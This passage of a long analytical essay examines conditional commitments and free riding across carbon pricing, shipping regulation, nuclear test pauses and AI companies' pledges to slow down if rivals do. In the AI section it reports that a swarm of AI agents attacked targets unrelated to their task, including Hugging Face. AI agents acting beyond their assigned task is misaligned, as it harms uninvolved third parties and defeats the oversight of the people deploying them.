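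A country can also meet an average price while taxing fuels very unevenly. If 30% of its emissions come from petrol and its petrol duty works out at $100 a tonne, the country already averages $30 and could leave its coal untaxed. Cramton and colleagues accept that the treaty would need some limit on uneven pricing but don't specify one. They prefer to count all existing fuel taxes, which is simple and would stop a government from offsetting the carbon charge by cutting petrol duty. But the total would leave out the coal subsidy unless inspectors deducted it.

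They reply that quantities are also hard to check. China had more than 18,000 coal mines when they wrote, and a corrupt government that under-reported its emissions could sell the supposedly spare permits abroad. Under a price commitment, a power station that dodges the charge reduces its own country's revenue, so the government has to collect more from others to meet the average price it committed to.

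Cramton and colleagues' stronger argument is that every country can promise to apply the same price, while governments would have to divide a world cap into national shares before any country could carry it out. The Kyoto negotiators tried to agree on such shares and failed.

A price commitment also exposes governments to less financial risk than a cap. A country might expect to emit 100 million tonnes and accept a cap of 90 million when permits cost $20 a tonne. If its economy grows faster than expected, emissions before any cuts might reach 110 million tonnes. At $20 a tonne, companies cut 10%, leaving 99 million, and the country has to buy 9 million permits for $180 million. Under a price commitment, it keeps the charge at $20 and buys no permits. Cramton and colleagues calculate an unexpected cost of $190 million under the cap and $10 million under the price commitment.

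But emissions also end up 9 million tonnes above the target under the price commitment, so the error harms the climate instead. The $180 million goes to whoever sells the permits, so it is a cost to this country but not to the world as a whole.

Cramton and colleagues say real forecasts can be much less accurate than in their example. They cite a US forecast made in 2000 that China would emit 1.5 billion tonnes in 2010, when it emitted over 7 billion. This looks like a confusion of units, because China already emitted more than 3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2000. If the forecast was in tonnes of carbon, it equals about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and actual emissions were roughly 30% higher rather than nearly 400% higher. A 30% error is still three times the error in their example.

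A government can break its promise whichever unit countries choose. With a price, inspectors could check compliance every year and a country that fell short could then raise its charge, whereas a target for 2030 may fall due long after the government that accepted it has left office. Cramton and colleagues also call a common commitment partly self-enforcing, because a country that defaults risks losing the others' contributions. This deterrent has the same drawback as releasing everyone from a treaty when one member stops contributing. MacKay and colleagues accept that their proposal needs enforcement as well as a common commitment.

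### Which premises hold up

There is good evidence for reciprocity, at least among individuals. Copenhagen also showed how hard it is to compare national targets. A common carbon price would partly solve this problem by replacing arguments about base years and growth forecasts with narrower ones about which taxes and subsidies to count.

The case for a common price over a common quantity is weaker for problems other than carbon. Under the Montreal Protocol, industrialised countries accepted the same percentage limits on their 1986 consumption of CFCs, and the treaty worked. A common quantity was possible because the chemicals were a small part of every economy and substitutes were becoming cheaper. Countries depend on fossil fuels to very different degrees, so an equal percentage cut would be much harder for some than for others. For carbon, a price is probably the better unit, provided governments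 are willing to charge one openly.

### Proposals for a common price among governments

In 2021, staff at the International Monetary Fund proposed a carbon price floor for a small group of large emitters. By 2030, the floor would be $75 a tonne for advanced economies, $50 for richer emerging economies such as China and $25 for poorer ones such as India. Commitments would still be measured in one unit, but the required price would vary by country. Poorer countries would get a lower price instead of a transfer, so rich governments wouldn't have to send money abroad, but every country would have a reason to argue for a lower band. Governments haven't adopted the plan.

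At the COP30 climate summit in Belém in November 2025, Brazil launched a coalition of countries with compulsory carbon markets. China and the EU were among those that endorsed it. The members agreed to work together on measuring emissions and on accounting rules. They did not set a common price, but their work could make national carbon prices easier to compare.

### The shipping framework

International shipping came closer to a common price. Shipping produces about 3% of world emissions, but the Paris pledges don't cover it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can vote on rules for ships from every country.

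By early 2025, more than 60 countries with about half the world's fleet supported a flat levy on every tonne that ships emit, according to *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025). They disagreed about the level. The EU proposed $100 a tonne and Pacific island states at least $150, while the main industry association, which also backed a levy, suggested $20. Brazil, China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the opponents. According to one analysis, the levy's supporters could probably have won a vote, but negotiators wanted broader agreement and dropped the levy.

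The compromise, called the net-zero framework, sets two targets for emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel. In 2028 the easier target is 4% below a reference level and the harder one is 17% below. Owners pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two targets.

Suppose a ship burns fuel at the reference level and emits 1,000 tonnes in 2028. It pays $380 a tonne on 40 tonnes and $100 a tonne on another 130, a total of $28,200. That averages about $28 a tonne across all its emissions, compared with $100 under the EU's levy. A ship that meets the harder target pays nothing for its remaining emissions.

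In April 2025, 63 countries voted for this framework and 16 voted against it. The EU, China, India and Brazil supported it, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates were among its opponents. Pacific island states abstained because they wanted something stronger. The United States had left the talks earlier that week.

The framework had several advantages that climate treaties lack. Ships burn similar fuels, so efforts are easy to compare. Adoption would need a two-thirds majority, after which the rules would take effect unless enough countries objected, so slow ratification couldn't delay them as it did the Doha Amendment. Port authorities can also inspect foreign ships, which makes it harder for an owner to avoid the rules by registering a ship in a country that opposes them.

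Opponents stopped the framework before the final vote. The US government threatened tariffs and sanctions against its supporters, and in October 2025 members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to Bureau Veritas, which certifies ships. If countries had split the same way on adoption, the framework would have received 46% of the vote.

A better unit wouldn't have removed this opposition. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports that the United States asked the IMO in March 2026 to abandon the framework and avoid mandates. Several oil producers also opposed it. Such governments resemble D without a transfer, since they would name zero however many others agreed to pay. The threat of tariffs also gave other countries a reason to vote against the framework that was unrelated to its costs or benefits.

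The adoption vote did not take place in 2026 either. The environment committee had set aside 4 December for it but used the day to continue its ordinary meeting, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Most countries still backed the main design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but the meeting ended without a deal.

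Instead, delegates approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two targets with a single one that would later split in two, but doesn't specify when, or how strict the new targets would be.

The outline would also let shipowners meet their obligations by investing in projects to reduce shipping emissions, possibly with a financial return. This option would undo much of the benefit of a common unit. A $380 payment into a fund costs every owner the same, but a $380 investment might lose one owner most of the money and earn another a profit. Inspectors would have to assess how much effort each project represented.

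Talks resume in April 2027. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said substantial changes must circulate for six months before members can adopt them, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). The Straits Times' *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal* gives 2029 as the earliest date for any carbon charge.

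## Whether acting first leads others to follow

Since 2024 the EU has charged for emissions from ships' voyages to and from its ports, whatever the IMO decides about a worldwide carbon charge. This is unilateral leadership, which means acting first without conditions, in the hope that others follow. The EU's earlier offer of a 30% cut held something back as a reward for others if they reciprocated. A unilateral leader gives up that reward at the start and has to influence others in some other way.

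### Why others may do less

In the four-country example, A's payment doesn't change what anyone else does, because another unit is worth 0.4 to each country no matter how much the others have paid. With pollution, the benefit of a further cut usually falls as the total cut rises. Hoel (1991) showed in *Global environmental problems* that other countries then respond to one country's extra cut by cutting less themselves.

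Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues model this simply in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*. If the total cut is Q and a country's own cut is q, its payoff is aQ − (b/2)Q² − (c/2)q², where b measures how fast the benefit of another unit falls and c how fast its cost rises. Each country cuts until the next unit costs it as much as it gains, so when A cuts one more unit, B cuts b/(b + c) less. In the four-country example b is zero, so no country reacts to another's cuts.

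The table shows the results when a is 12 and both b and c are 1.

| | A cuts | B cuts | Total | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts in its own interest | 4 | 4 | 8 | 56 | 56 |
| A commits to cutting 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 49.5 | 63 |
| Both make the best joint cut | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

When A cuts two more units, B cuts one less, so the total rises by only one and only B gains. Schwerhoff and colleagues write that high costs make this free riding worse, but their formula implies the opposite. If the cost parameter c were 3, B would offset only a quarter of A's extra cut, because B's own costs would change more steeply with each unit.

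Leading can also weaken a country's position in later talks. Suppose everyone knows that A will cut 6 if negotiations fail. B then gets 63 without a deal, so it rejects the equal agreement that would give it 57.6. If the two can pay each other and share the gains from a deal equally, B ends up with 64.35 and A with 50.85, less than the 57.6 A would have had without the commitment. Hoel found that acting early can leave total emissions higher than waiting would.

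Markets can also undo part of the leader's cut. When the leader burns less oil or coal, the price falls and other countries burn more. Factories may move abroad too. But trade also affects incomes. Copeland and Taylor (2005) split a country's response to others' cuts into free riding, this kind of leakage and an income effect. Once trade is included, the country may raise or lower its own emissions in response.

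### How leadership could work

Schwerhoff and colleagues contrast six possible positive responses with free riding and the two market effects. In one, others respond because the leader has revealed something about costs.

Suppose two countries can each contribute one unit of effort. A unit costs either 0.3 or 1, the same for both countries, and returns 0.4 to each of them. Only A knows the cost, and B will contribute only if it is at least 86% sure that the cost is low. A can try to convince B by contributing part of its unit early, but even if the cost is high, A could gain by contributing a little, luring B into contributing, and then stopping. If A contributes k early and B then contributes its full unit, A gets 0.4(1 + k) − k when the cost is high, which stays positive until k reaches two-thirds. So B has reason to believe A only after A has contributed two-thirds of its unit. Persuading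 B this way also requires A to know something B doesn't, and Schwerhoff and colleagues concede that much of what governments know about the cost of climate policy is public.

Even if nobody knows the cost in advance, a country that acts first can help others learn it, provided its economy resembles theirs. This can encourage cautious governments, which cut less when costs are uncertain. A small country can be as useful an example as a large one.

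Leaders can also make cutting emissions cheaper for everyone. From 2000, Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which created much of the early demand for panels. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, learned to make them at lower cost, and module prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Governments buying panels in 2020 benefited from the lower prices whether or not they admired or trusted Germany. In a 2013 simulation study by Valentina Bosetti and Enrica De Cian, such spillovers outweighed the effects of free riding and cheaper fuel after an initial period.

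The effect of setting a norm is harder to measure. In Schwerhoff and colleagues' model, a follower that adopts the leader's norm counts the benefits to both countries and doubles its cut. Under their formula, the follower's response is between half of the leader's cut and all of it. But the follower would have made the lower of those cuts without a leader, so leadership adds between nothing and half of the leader's cut.

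They conclude that nobody can yet tell whether the positive or negative effects are larger overall. That seems right, so the answer probably differs from case to case. Solar panels are a strong case for leadership because the followers saved money. A leader that shows only that a policy is possible but expensive gives others less reason to copy it.

### Leading by example in the laboratory

*Leading-by-example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2023) pooled data from 14 public goods experiments in which the experimenters picked one group member at random as leader, who contributed first in view of the others. Players contributed 37.9% of their money on average without a leader and 50.7% with one. Only 11 of the experiments included groups both with and without a leader. In those, having a leader raised contributions by about 11 percentage points, after adjustment for differences in design.

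Leaders gave 59.6% of their tokens and followers 47.8%. In a group of four where each member starts with 100 tokens and every token given returns 0.4 to each member, those averages would leave the leader with about 122 tokens and each follower with 133. A member of a group without a leader would have about 123. So the leader ends up with roughly the same amount as without a leader, and the followers collect nearly all the gain. Researchers call this gap the leader's curse.

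Followers each gave about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token the leader gave. With three followers, one more token from the leader would then bring in another 2.1, and the leader would get back 0.4 × 3.1, or 1.24. The leader gains as long as each follower adds more than 0.5, the same as the matching rate that makes giving worthwhile in a group of four. But the groups stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds, so leaders could also adjust to followers, and the true effect of one more token may be smaller than 0.7.

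Whether others follow also depends on who knows what. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, put 192 Nottingham students into pairs that changed every round. Each student could keep 40 pence or give it up, in which case both members of the pair received 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability.

When both players knew the amount, letting one move first had no effect on total contributions. When only the leader knew it, contributions were 50% higher if the follower could see the leader's choice. Followers copied a contribution 80.6% of the time.

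Most of the change in leaders' behaviour came at 30 pence, where they contributed in 75% of cases instead of 15%. A follower who knew the amount was 30 would lose 10 pence by contributing, but one who knew only that the leader had contributed could expect the average of 30 and 60, which is 45, and so gain 5. Leaders could therefore get followers to contribute when followers did not know the exact amount, and both benefited.

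Potters and colleagues conclude that followers were responding to information, not reciprocating. The pooled experiments seem to contradict this, since their leaders knew no more than anybody else and still raised contributions. The difference may be that partners changed in the Nottingham experiment, so a leader couldn't respond in the next round to a follower who had let her down, while leaders in the pooled experiments could. Governments deal with one another for decades, so their situation is closer to that of the pooled experiments.

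Leading by example is a fairly weak way to get others to contribute. In a 2018 experiment, Gürerk and colleagues found that letting a player reward or punish others raised contributions more than leading by example did. Combining those powers with leading by example brought no further improvement.

### How carbon prices spread

Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. By 2025 the World Bank counted 80 carbon taxes and emissions trading systems, covering about 28% of world emissions. Governments that acted later may have copied the earlier ones, or they may have responded separately to the same science and advisers. Some had to join the EU's trading system as a condition of EU membership.

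Manuel Linsenmeier, Adil Mohommad and Gregor Schwerhoff tried to separate these explanations in 2023. They found that adoption in one country helped predict later adoption in others with close ties to it. In their simulations, for most countries, the emissions cuts that followed abroad could exceed those at home. If this is even roughly right, judging a carbon tax by domestic emissions alone misses much of its effect. But the estimate comes from observed patterns, and countries with close ties share many other influences that could also explain them.

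Countries can also adopt a carbon price without matching the leader's effort. Many of the newer systems charge a few dollars per tonne, far below the EU's price.

### The EU's border charge

Since January 2026 the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Its main purpose is to stop production from moving to countries without a carbon price. It also gives those countries more reason to adopt one, because the EU deducts any carbon price already paid abroad from the charge.

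If producing a tonne of Turkish steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the importer owes €150 once the charge applies in full. If Turkey charges €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the total bill is still €150, but Turkey collects €60 of it and the EU collects €90. The drawback for Turkey is that its steelmakers also pay the €30 charge on steel sold at home, where there is no EU bill to reduce.

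Turkey sends around 40% of its exports to the EU, and in July 2025 its parliament passed a climate law that provides for an emissions trading system. Ministers and exporters openly linked the law to the EU's border charge. India set emissions limits per unit of output for several industries in October 2025, but it had been planning a carbon market for years. Britain plans its own border charge for 2027 and is negotiating to link its trading system with the EU's, which would exempt British exporters from the EU charge.

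Other countries have fought the charge. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and the United States obtained a promise of "additional flexibilities" in its trade deal with the EU that August. India, which calls the charge an unfair trade barrier, didn't win an exemption in its January 2026 trade agreement with the EU, but the EU promised it any concession that other countries receive. If the EU grants too many concessions, it will remove other countries' reason to adopt a carbon price.

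All these responses came before the charge cost much, so governments have so far reacted mainly to what they expect. Under the schedule adopted in 2023, importers in 2026 pay for only 2.5% of a benchmark level of emissions, plus anything above the benchmark. The full charge applies from 2034. An exporter could also lower its bill without lowering emissions by sending its cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

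The border charge combines acting first with setting a condition. The EU first put a carbon price on its own industry without asking for anything in return. It now offers each trading partner a standing bargain that the partner can accept on its own. This avoids the problem that weakened the EU's 30% offer, in which each side waited for the other to act.

### Do voters want to wait for others?

A country can more easily cut emissions first if its voters will support the cuts even when other countries do less. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use conditional on other countries' cuts. People were much more willing to impose economic sanctions on polluting countries or shame them publicly than to respond by polluting more themselves. Support for sanctions and shaming was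 higher when the polluting countries were breaking a treaty.

Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer (2015) ran survey experiments in the United States and India and found that support for acting alone was fairly robust, even when the questions drew attention to other countries' inaction. In 2019 Bernauer and Liam Beiser-McGrath found that news of others failing to meet their commitments mostly did not turn Americans and Chinese against the Paris Agreement.

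On the other side, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve reported in 2013 that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred climate agreements that included more countries. The results are compatible, since a person may prefer a broad agreement and still not want to abandon a narrow one. But answering a survey doesn't commit anyone to paying higher fuel bills, and support for a general policy often drops once a government specifies the tax.

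A country's unconditional effort may also help it obtain money. Aklin and colleagues found that countries asking for financial or technical transfers gained foreign public support for them only if they combined the conditional pledge with an ambitious unconditional one. This suggests that foreign voters would have viewed Ethiopia's request more favorably if the country had pledged an unconditional cut well above 14%.

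### Is fear of free riders the real obstacle?

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that if free riding were the main obstacle to climate action, governments would match one another's policies and do little without a treaty that restrained free riders. In their view, governments have done neither. The EU kept its Kyoto target after the United States left, and many governments adopted climate policies without any assurance that their rivals would do the same.

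They think conflict within countries explains policy better. A carbon price takes money from coal companies and their workers and helps makers of wind turbines. Policy depends on which side is stronger. Australia's history fits this explanation well. It introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014 after a change of government, with no comparable change in other countries' actions. Canada dropped its carbon charge on consumers in April 2025 because it had become a political burden at home.

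Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, dispute what the theory predicts. The two-country table above supports their objection. Without any agreement, each country still cuts 4 units because it benefits from its own cuts, and when A cuts more, B cuts less. A standard model of free riding therefore predicts too little action, not none, and it doesn't predict that countries will match each other's cuts. So evidence that governments act alone and don't reciprocate can't refute the model.

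The objection defends the theory, but it doesn't show that free riding stops a particular government from acting. A better test is whether opposition fades once others act. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits. This looks like a conditional commitment whose condition had not been met. China and India later made pledges under the Paris Agreement, but most Republican politicians still opposed American participation. Other countries' inaction seems to have been an argument these politicians used more than their actual reason for opposing it.

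If Aklin and Mildenberger are mostly right, a promise conditional on foreign action will often fail to persuade the people blocking policy at home. It could still help where those people are exporters with foreign competitors. A steel company that fears losing sales to a country without a carbon price has less to fear if that country adopts one. The border charge had a similar effect in Turkey, where it gave exporters a reason to support a policy they might otherwise have resisted. Domestic conflict and free riding are hard to separate in such cases, because the company objects to domestic policy over what other countries do.

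### Whether defection spreads

The second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement offers a test of these views. President Donald Trump ordered it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. If other governments behaved like the countries in Hoel's model, they would cut emissions slightly more to make up for some of the loss. If they were conditional cooperators, they would cut less. If domestic politics mattered most, their cuts would change little.

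No other government had left the Paris Agreement by the time the American exit took effect. In September 2025 China announced its first target for an absolute cut in emissions, to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. In November the EU agreed on a 90% cut by 2040 but allowed foreign carbon credits to count toward part of it. Many countries submitted their new pledges months late, and outside analysts judged China's target weak. Nobody can say how much stronger the pledges would have been if the United States had stayed in the agreement.

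This fits the domestic explanation best, but it is a weak test. The Paris Agreement doesn't bind members to their targets, so a government that wants to do less can do so without leaving.

Defection did spread among banks. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had promised to align their lending with climate goals, lost the six largest American banks between December 2024 and January 2025. Canadian and Japanese banks followed, then HSBC and Barclays, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. The banks compete for the same clients, so each exit made staying more costly for the remaining members. But American politicians had also threatened members with legal action, which may have driven several banks out regardless of what the others did.

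### First moves that lapse if nobody matches them

A country can also act first for a limited time. In the four-country example, suppose A pays in the first of ten years and stops if the others don't join. The attempt costs A 0.6. If the other three join and keep paying, A gains 0.6 in each of the nine remaining years, or 5.4 in total. The attempt is therefore worth making if A thinks it has more than about an 11% chance of working. Acting first also settles who goes first, a problem that causes many mutual promises to fail.

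The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried acting first on 6 August 1985, when the Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests until the end of the year and offered to continue the pause if the United States stopped too. The Reagan administration refused. It wanted tests to develop new weapons and check old ones, doubted that it could detect Soviet cheating, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests.

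Gorbachev extended the Soviet pause in nuclear testing several times, even though the United States carried out more than 20 tests during it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after nearly 19 months. Each extension made the threat to resume less believable, so the Americans could keep testing without provoking an immediate response. The larger problem was that the US government preferred that both countries test rather than neither.

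The pause did produce one lasting gain. In 1986 the Soviet government let American scientists place seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban.

Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with a one-year pause in nuclear testing. France suspended its tests the following April, and in the autumn Congress imposed a nine-month American pause. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994. The offer had hardly changed since 1985, but the Cold War had ended and many members of Congress wanted to stop testing for their own reasons.

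Russia made a more cautious offer in September 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin said Russia would keep to its limits, including 1,550 deployed warheads on each side, for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump said in October that it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing before the treaty expired. Trump then called for a new and better treaty. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

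This required less of Russia than the 1985 pause had. Russia didn't have to stop anything it was doing, and neither side could add many warheads within a few months. But New START inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's data exchanges in 2023. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads are inside each missile. So either government could have exceeded 1,550 warheads without the other being sure, or claimed that the other already had.

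## What AI companies have said about slowing down if others do

An AI company that slows down to make its systems safer loses ground to its competitors, while everyone, including those competitors, benefits from the lower risk. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that employees of the leading AI companies signed in July 2026, Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally."

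Since 2018, several AI companies have made promises or reserved rights that depend on what their rivals do. In nearly all cases, the company itself judges whether the condition has been met.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit. It feared that late-stage development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

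In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. This goes much further than slowing down, and it depends on another project's lead rather than on anyone else slowing down. If OpenAI kept the promise, the leading project would have one fewer competitor and more time to be careful.

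OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. However, OpenAI decides whether the project is close enough and whether its values are acceptable. It could also avoid acting by failing to reach an agreement with the project. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions, although several rivals describe themselves as safety-conscious and expect AGI within years.

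The promise is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statements. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, supports "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed" over a race with a single winner. Helping the strongest rival finish first would make a single winner more likely.

### Policies that relax when rivals are careless

The large developers later adopted if-then safety policies, in which a model's capabilities determine the safeguards it needs. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026. Each version discussed below also has a clause about competitors.

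| | What the company may do | Trigger | Judge | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Require weaker safeguards for its own models | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | It must announce the change, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decide not to adopt its own protocols | Other developers don't adopt similar ones | Google DeepMind | Left open |
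| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue development without adequate safeguards | It lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Anthropic | It publishes reports on the risks |

Anthropic's conditional commitment replaced a stronger promise. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety standards for them. By October 2024, it had added that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, in which case it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the pledge to pause.

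Anthropic would now hold back only when it is well ahead, which is also when it has the least to lose by doing so. Such a lead may be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the US companies with the most capable models are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. Suppose a rival has released a model that creates a 5% chance of disaster, and a second company's release would raise the chance to 6%. If the second company held its model back, it would give up all revenue from the model to remove a sixth of the risk. It might also lose the money and influence it needs for safety research.

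But once one company has moved, all the others can reason in the same way. In the four-country example, D would lose the others' payments if its default released them from their promises. A careless AI company may lose much less. If its rivals weaken their safeguards in response, most of the added danger falls on the public, and the company has already won its customers. These clauses protect a careful company from bearing the burden alone, but they do little to prevent the release that triggers them. OpenAI's clause at least keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to.

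### Offers to slow down if others do

The offers of 2026 reverse the condition, so that a company would restrain itself more if others did the same. In January, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in Davos asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. He said he thought so. That condition would be hard to meet, since one small laboratory anywhere could block the pause by refusing to join, and an answer in an interview doesn't bind a company.

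Anthropic went further in June, when it said it would expect to slow or pause its own development if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition is easier to meet than Hassabis's because it leaves out companies that are far behind. "Verifiably" means that a rival's word would not be enough, but Anthropic didn't specify how much the others would have to slow down, for how long, or who would confirm it. "Expect" is also weaker than "promise", so Anthropic could decline to slow down even if the condition were met.

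The effect of the condition depends heavily on which developers count as near the frontier. Amodei wrote in November that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A few American companies can't meet the condition by themselves if it includes Chinese developers, but if it excludes them, Anthropic could end up slowing down while Chinese developers catch up.

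Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, repeats its author's judgment from June that Anthropic's pledge was "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals would always refuse. The pledge has indeed required nothing of Anthropic so far. But the same objection would apply to a treaty with a threshold of four, which is safe to sign because signatories may never have to act. A more specific defect is that Anthropic's pledge depends on what the others do rather than what they commit to. If OpenAI and Google made the identical offer, each of the three could wait for the other two to slow down, and all three could keep racing without breaking their word.

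A better conditional commitment would take effect once all the companies it names had signed the same terms, with the same starting date, but no company has published one.

At about the same time, OpenAI argued in *built for broad benefit* that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed", and that powerful systems must remain under human control. The previous November, its position had been closer to Anthropic's. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI wanted the leading laboratories to agree on shared safety principles and on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics".

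### What researchers asked for and what they could promise

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that progress.

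The signatories wanted slowing down to be an option, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet or promise to do anything themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to a headline in The Information that The AI Daily Brief listed. Endorsing it was easy for a company because the letter left the next step to the government.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a better reason to think the letter mattered. He signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. Someone at Google who privately favours a slowdown can see from the list of signatories that senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic are at least open to one, and people at those companies can see the same about Google. Each then has less reason to expect the others to refuse. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms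 voluntarily, before the government got involved.

A more demanding proposal in May 2026 called for a conditional work stoppage by the researchers who build the models, so that the promise wouldn't need their employers' consent.

Such a stoppage could work like an assurance contract. For example, 1,000 senior researchers at four companies could be asked to sign a pledge to stop work on more capable models, which would take effect once 800 had signed, including at least 150 at each company. Researchers would then not risk their careers in a small protest, and no company would lose its staff while the other three kept theirs. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret until 800 had signed, since employers might otherwise dismiss the first people to sign.

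Researchers who pledge to stop work may not follow through. Most of the people who signed the Free State Project's pledge didn't move in time, and researchers who stopped work would risk large salaries. Companies could also replace some of the strikers, increasingly with their own models. According to Anthropic figures cited by Tech Trenches, Claude models lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. If that share keeps rising, researchers' threat to stop work will weaken just when they think a slowdown is most urgent.

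### The one step in Amodei's plan that had no condition

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the growth in their models' capabilities. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage.

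His plan had three steps:

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | Each company | This step, immediately |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | The industry, with government support | Nothing specific |
| Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones | Governments | Nothing specific |

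Only the first was unconditional. The evaluators would report incidents, help assess how a company trained its models, and check whether it followed its own safety practices. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Altman replied the same day in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He agreed about the need to pace the frontier, called the evaluators a great idea, and wrote that OpenAI would "do the same". As supporters of unilateral leadership hope, the leader acted first and a rival followed within hours. However, this was an easy case, because a company that lets evaluators in gives up some privacy and staff time but can keep training at full speed.

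The evaluators would matter more if they made the other two steps possible, because a company that promises to slow down once its rivals do needs a way to know whether they have. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had already started work inside Anthropic on 12 August. According to Tech Trenches, METR reported on 5 November that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. An outside evaluator can therefore learn things that no rival could, but rivals may have to accept its conclusions without seeing the evidence.

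The rest of the plan had broad support, but none of those who agreed to it named a limit that their own company would accept if the others did. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella joined Altman in agreeing within hours, that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented, and that Washington then called the idea a hoax.

Amodei also explained why he was asking for this after dismissing earlier calls for a pause. He wrote that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, so extra time would have been of little use. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

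### Anthropic delays its next model

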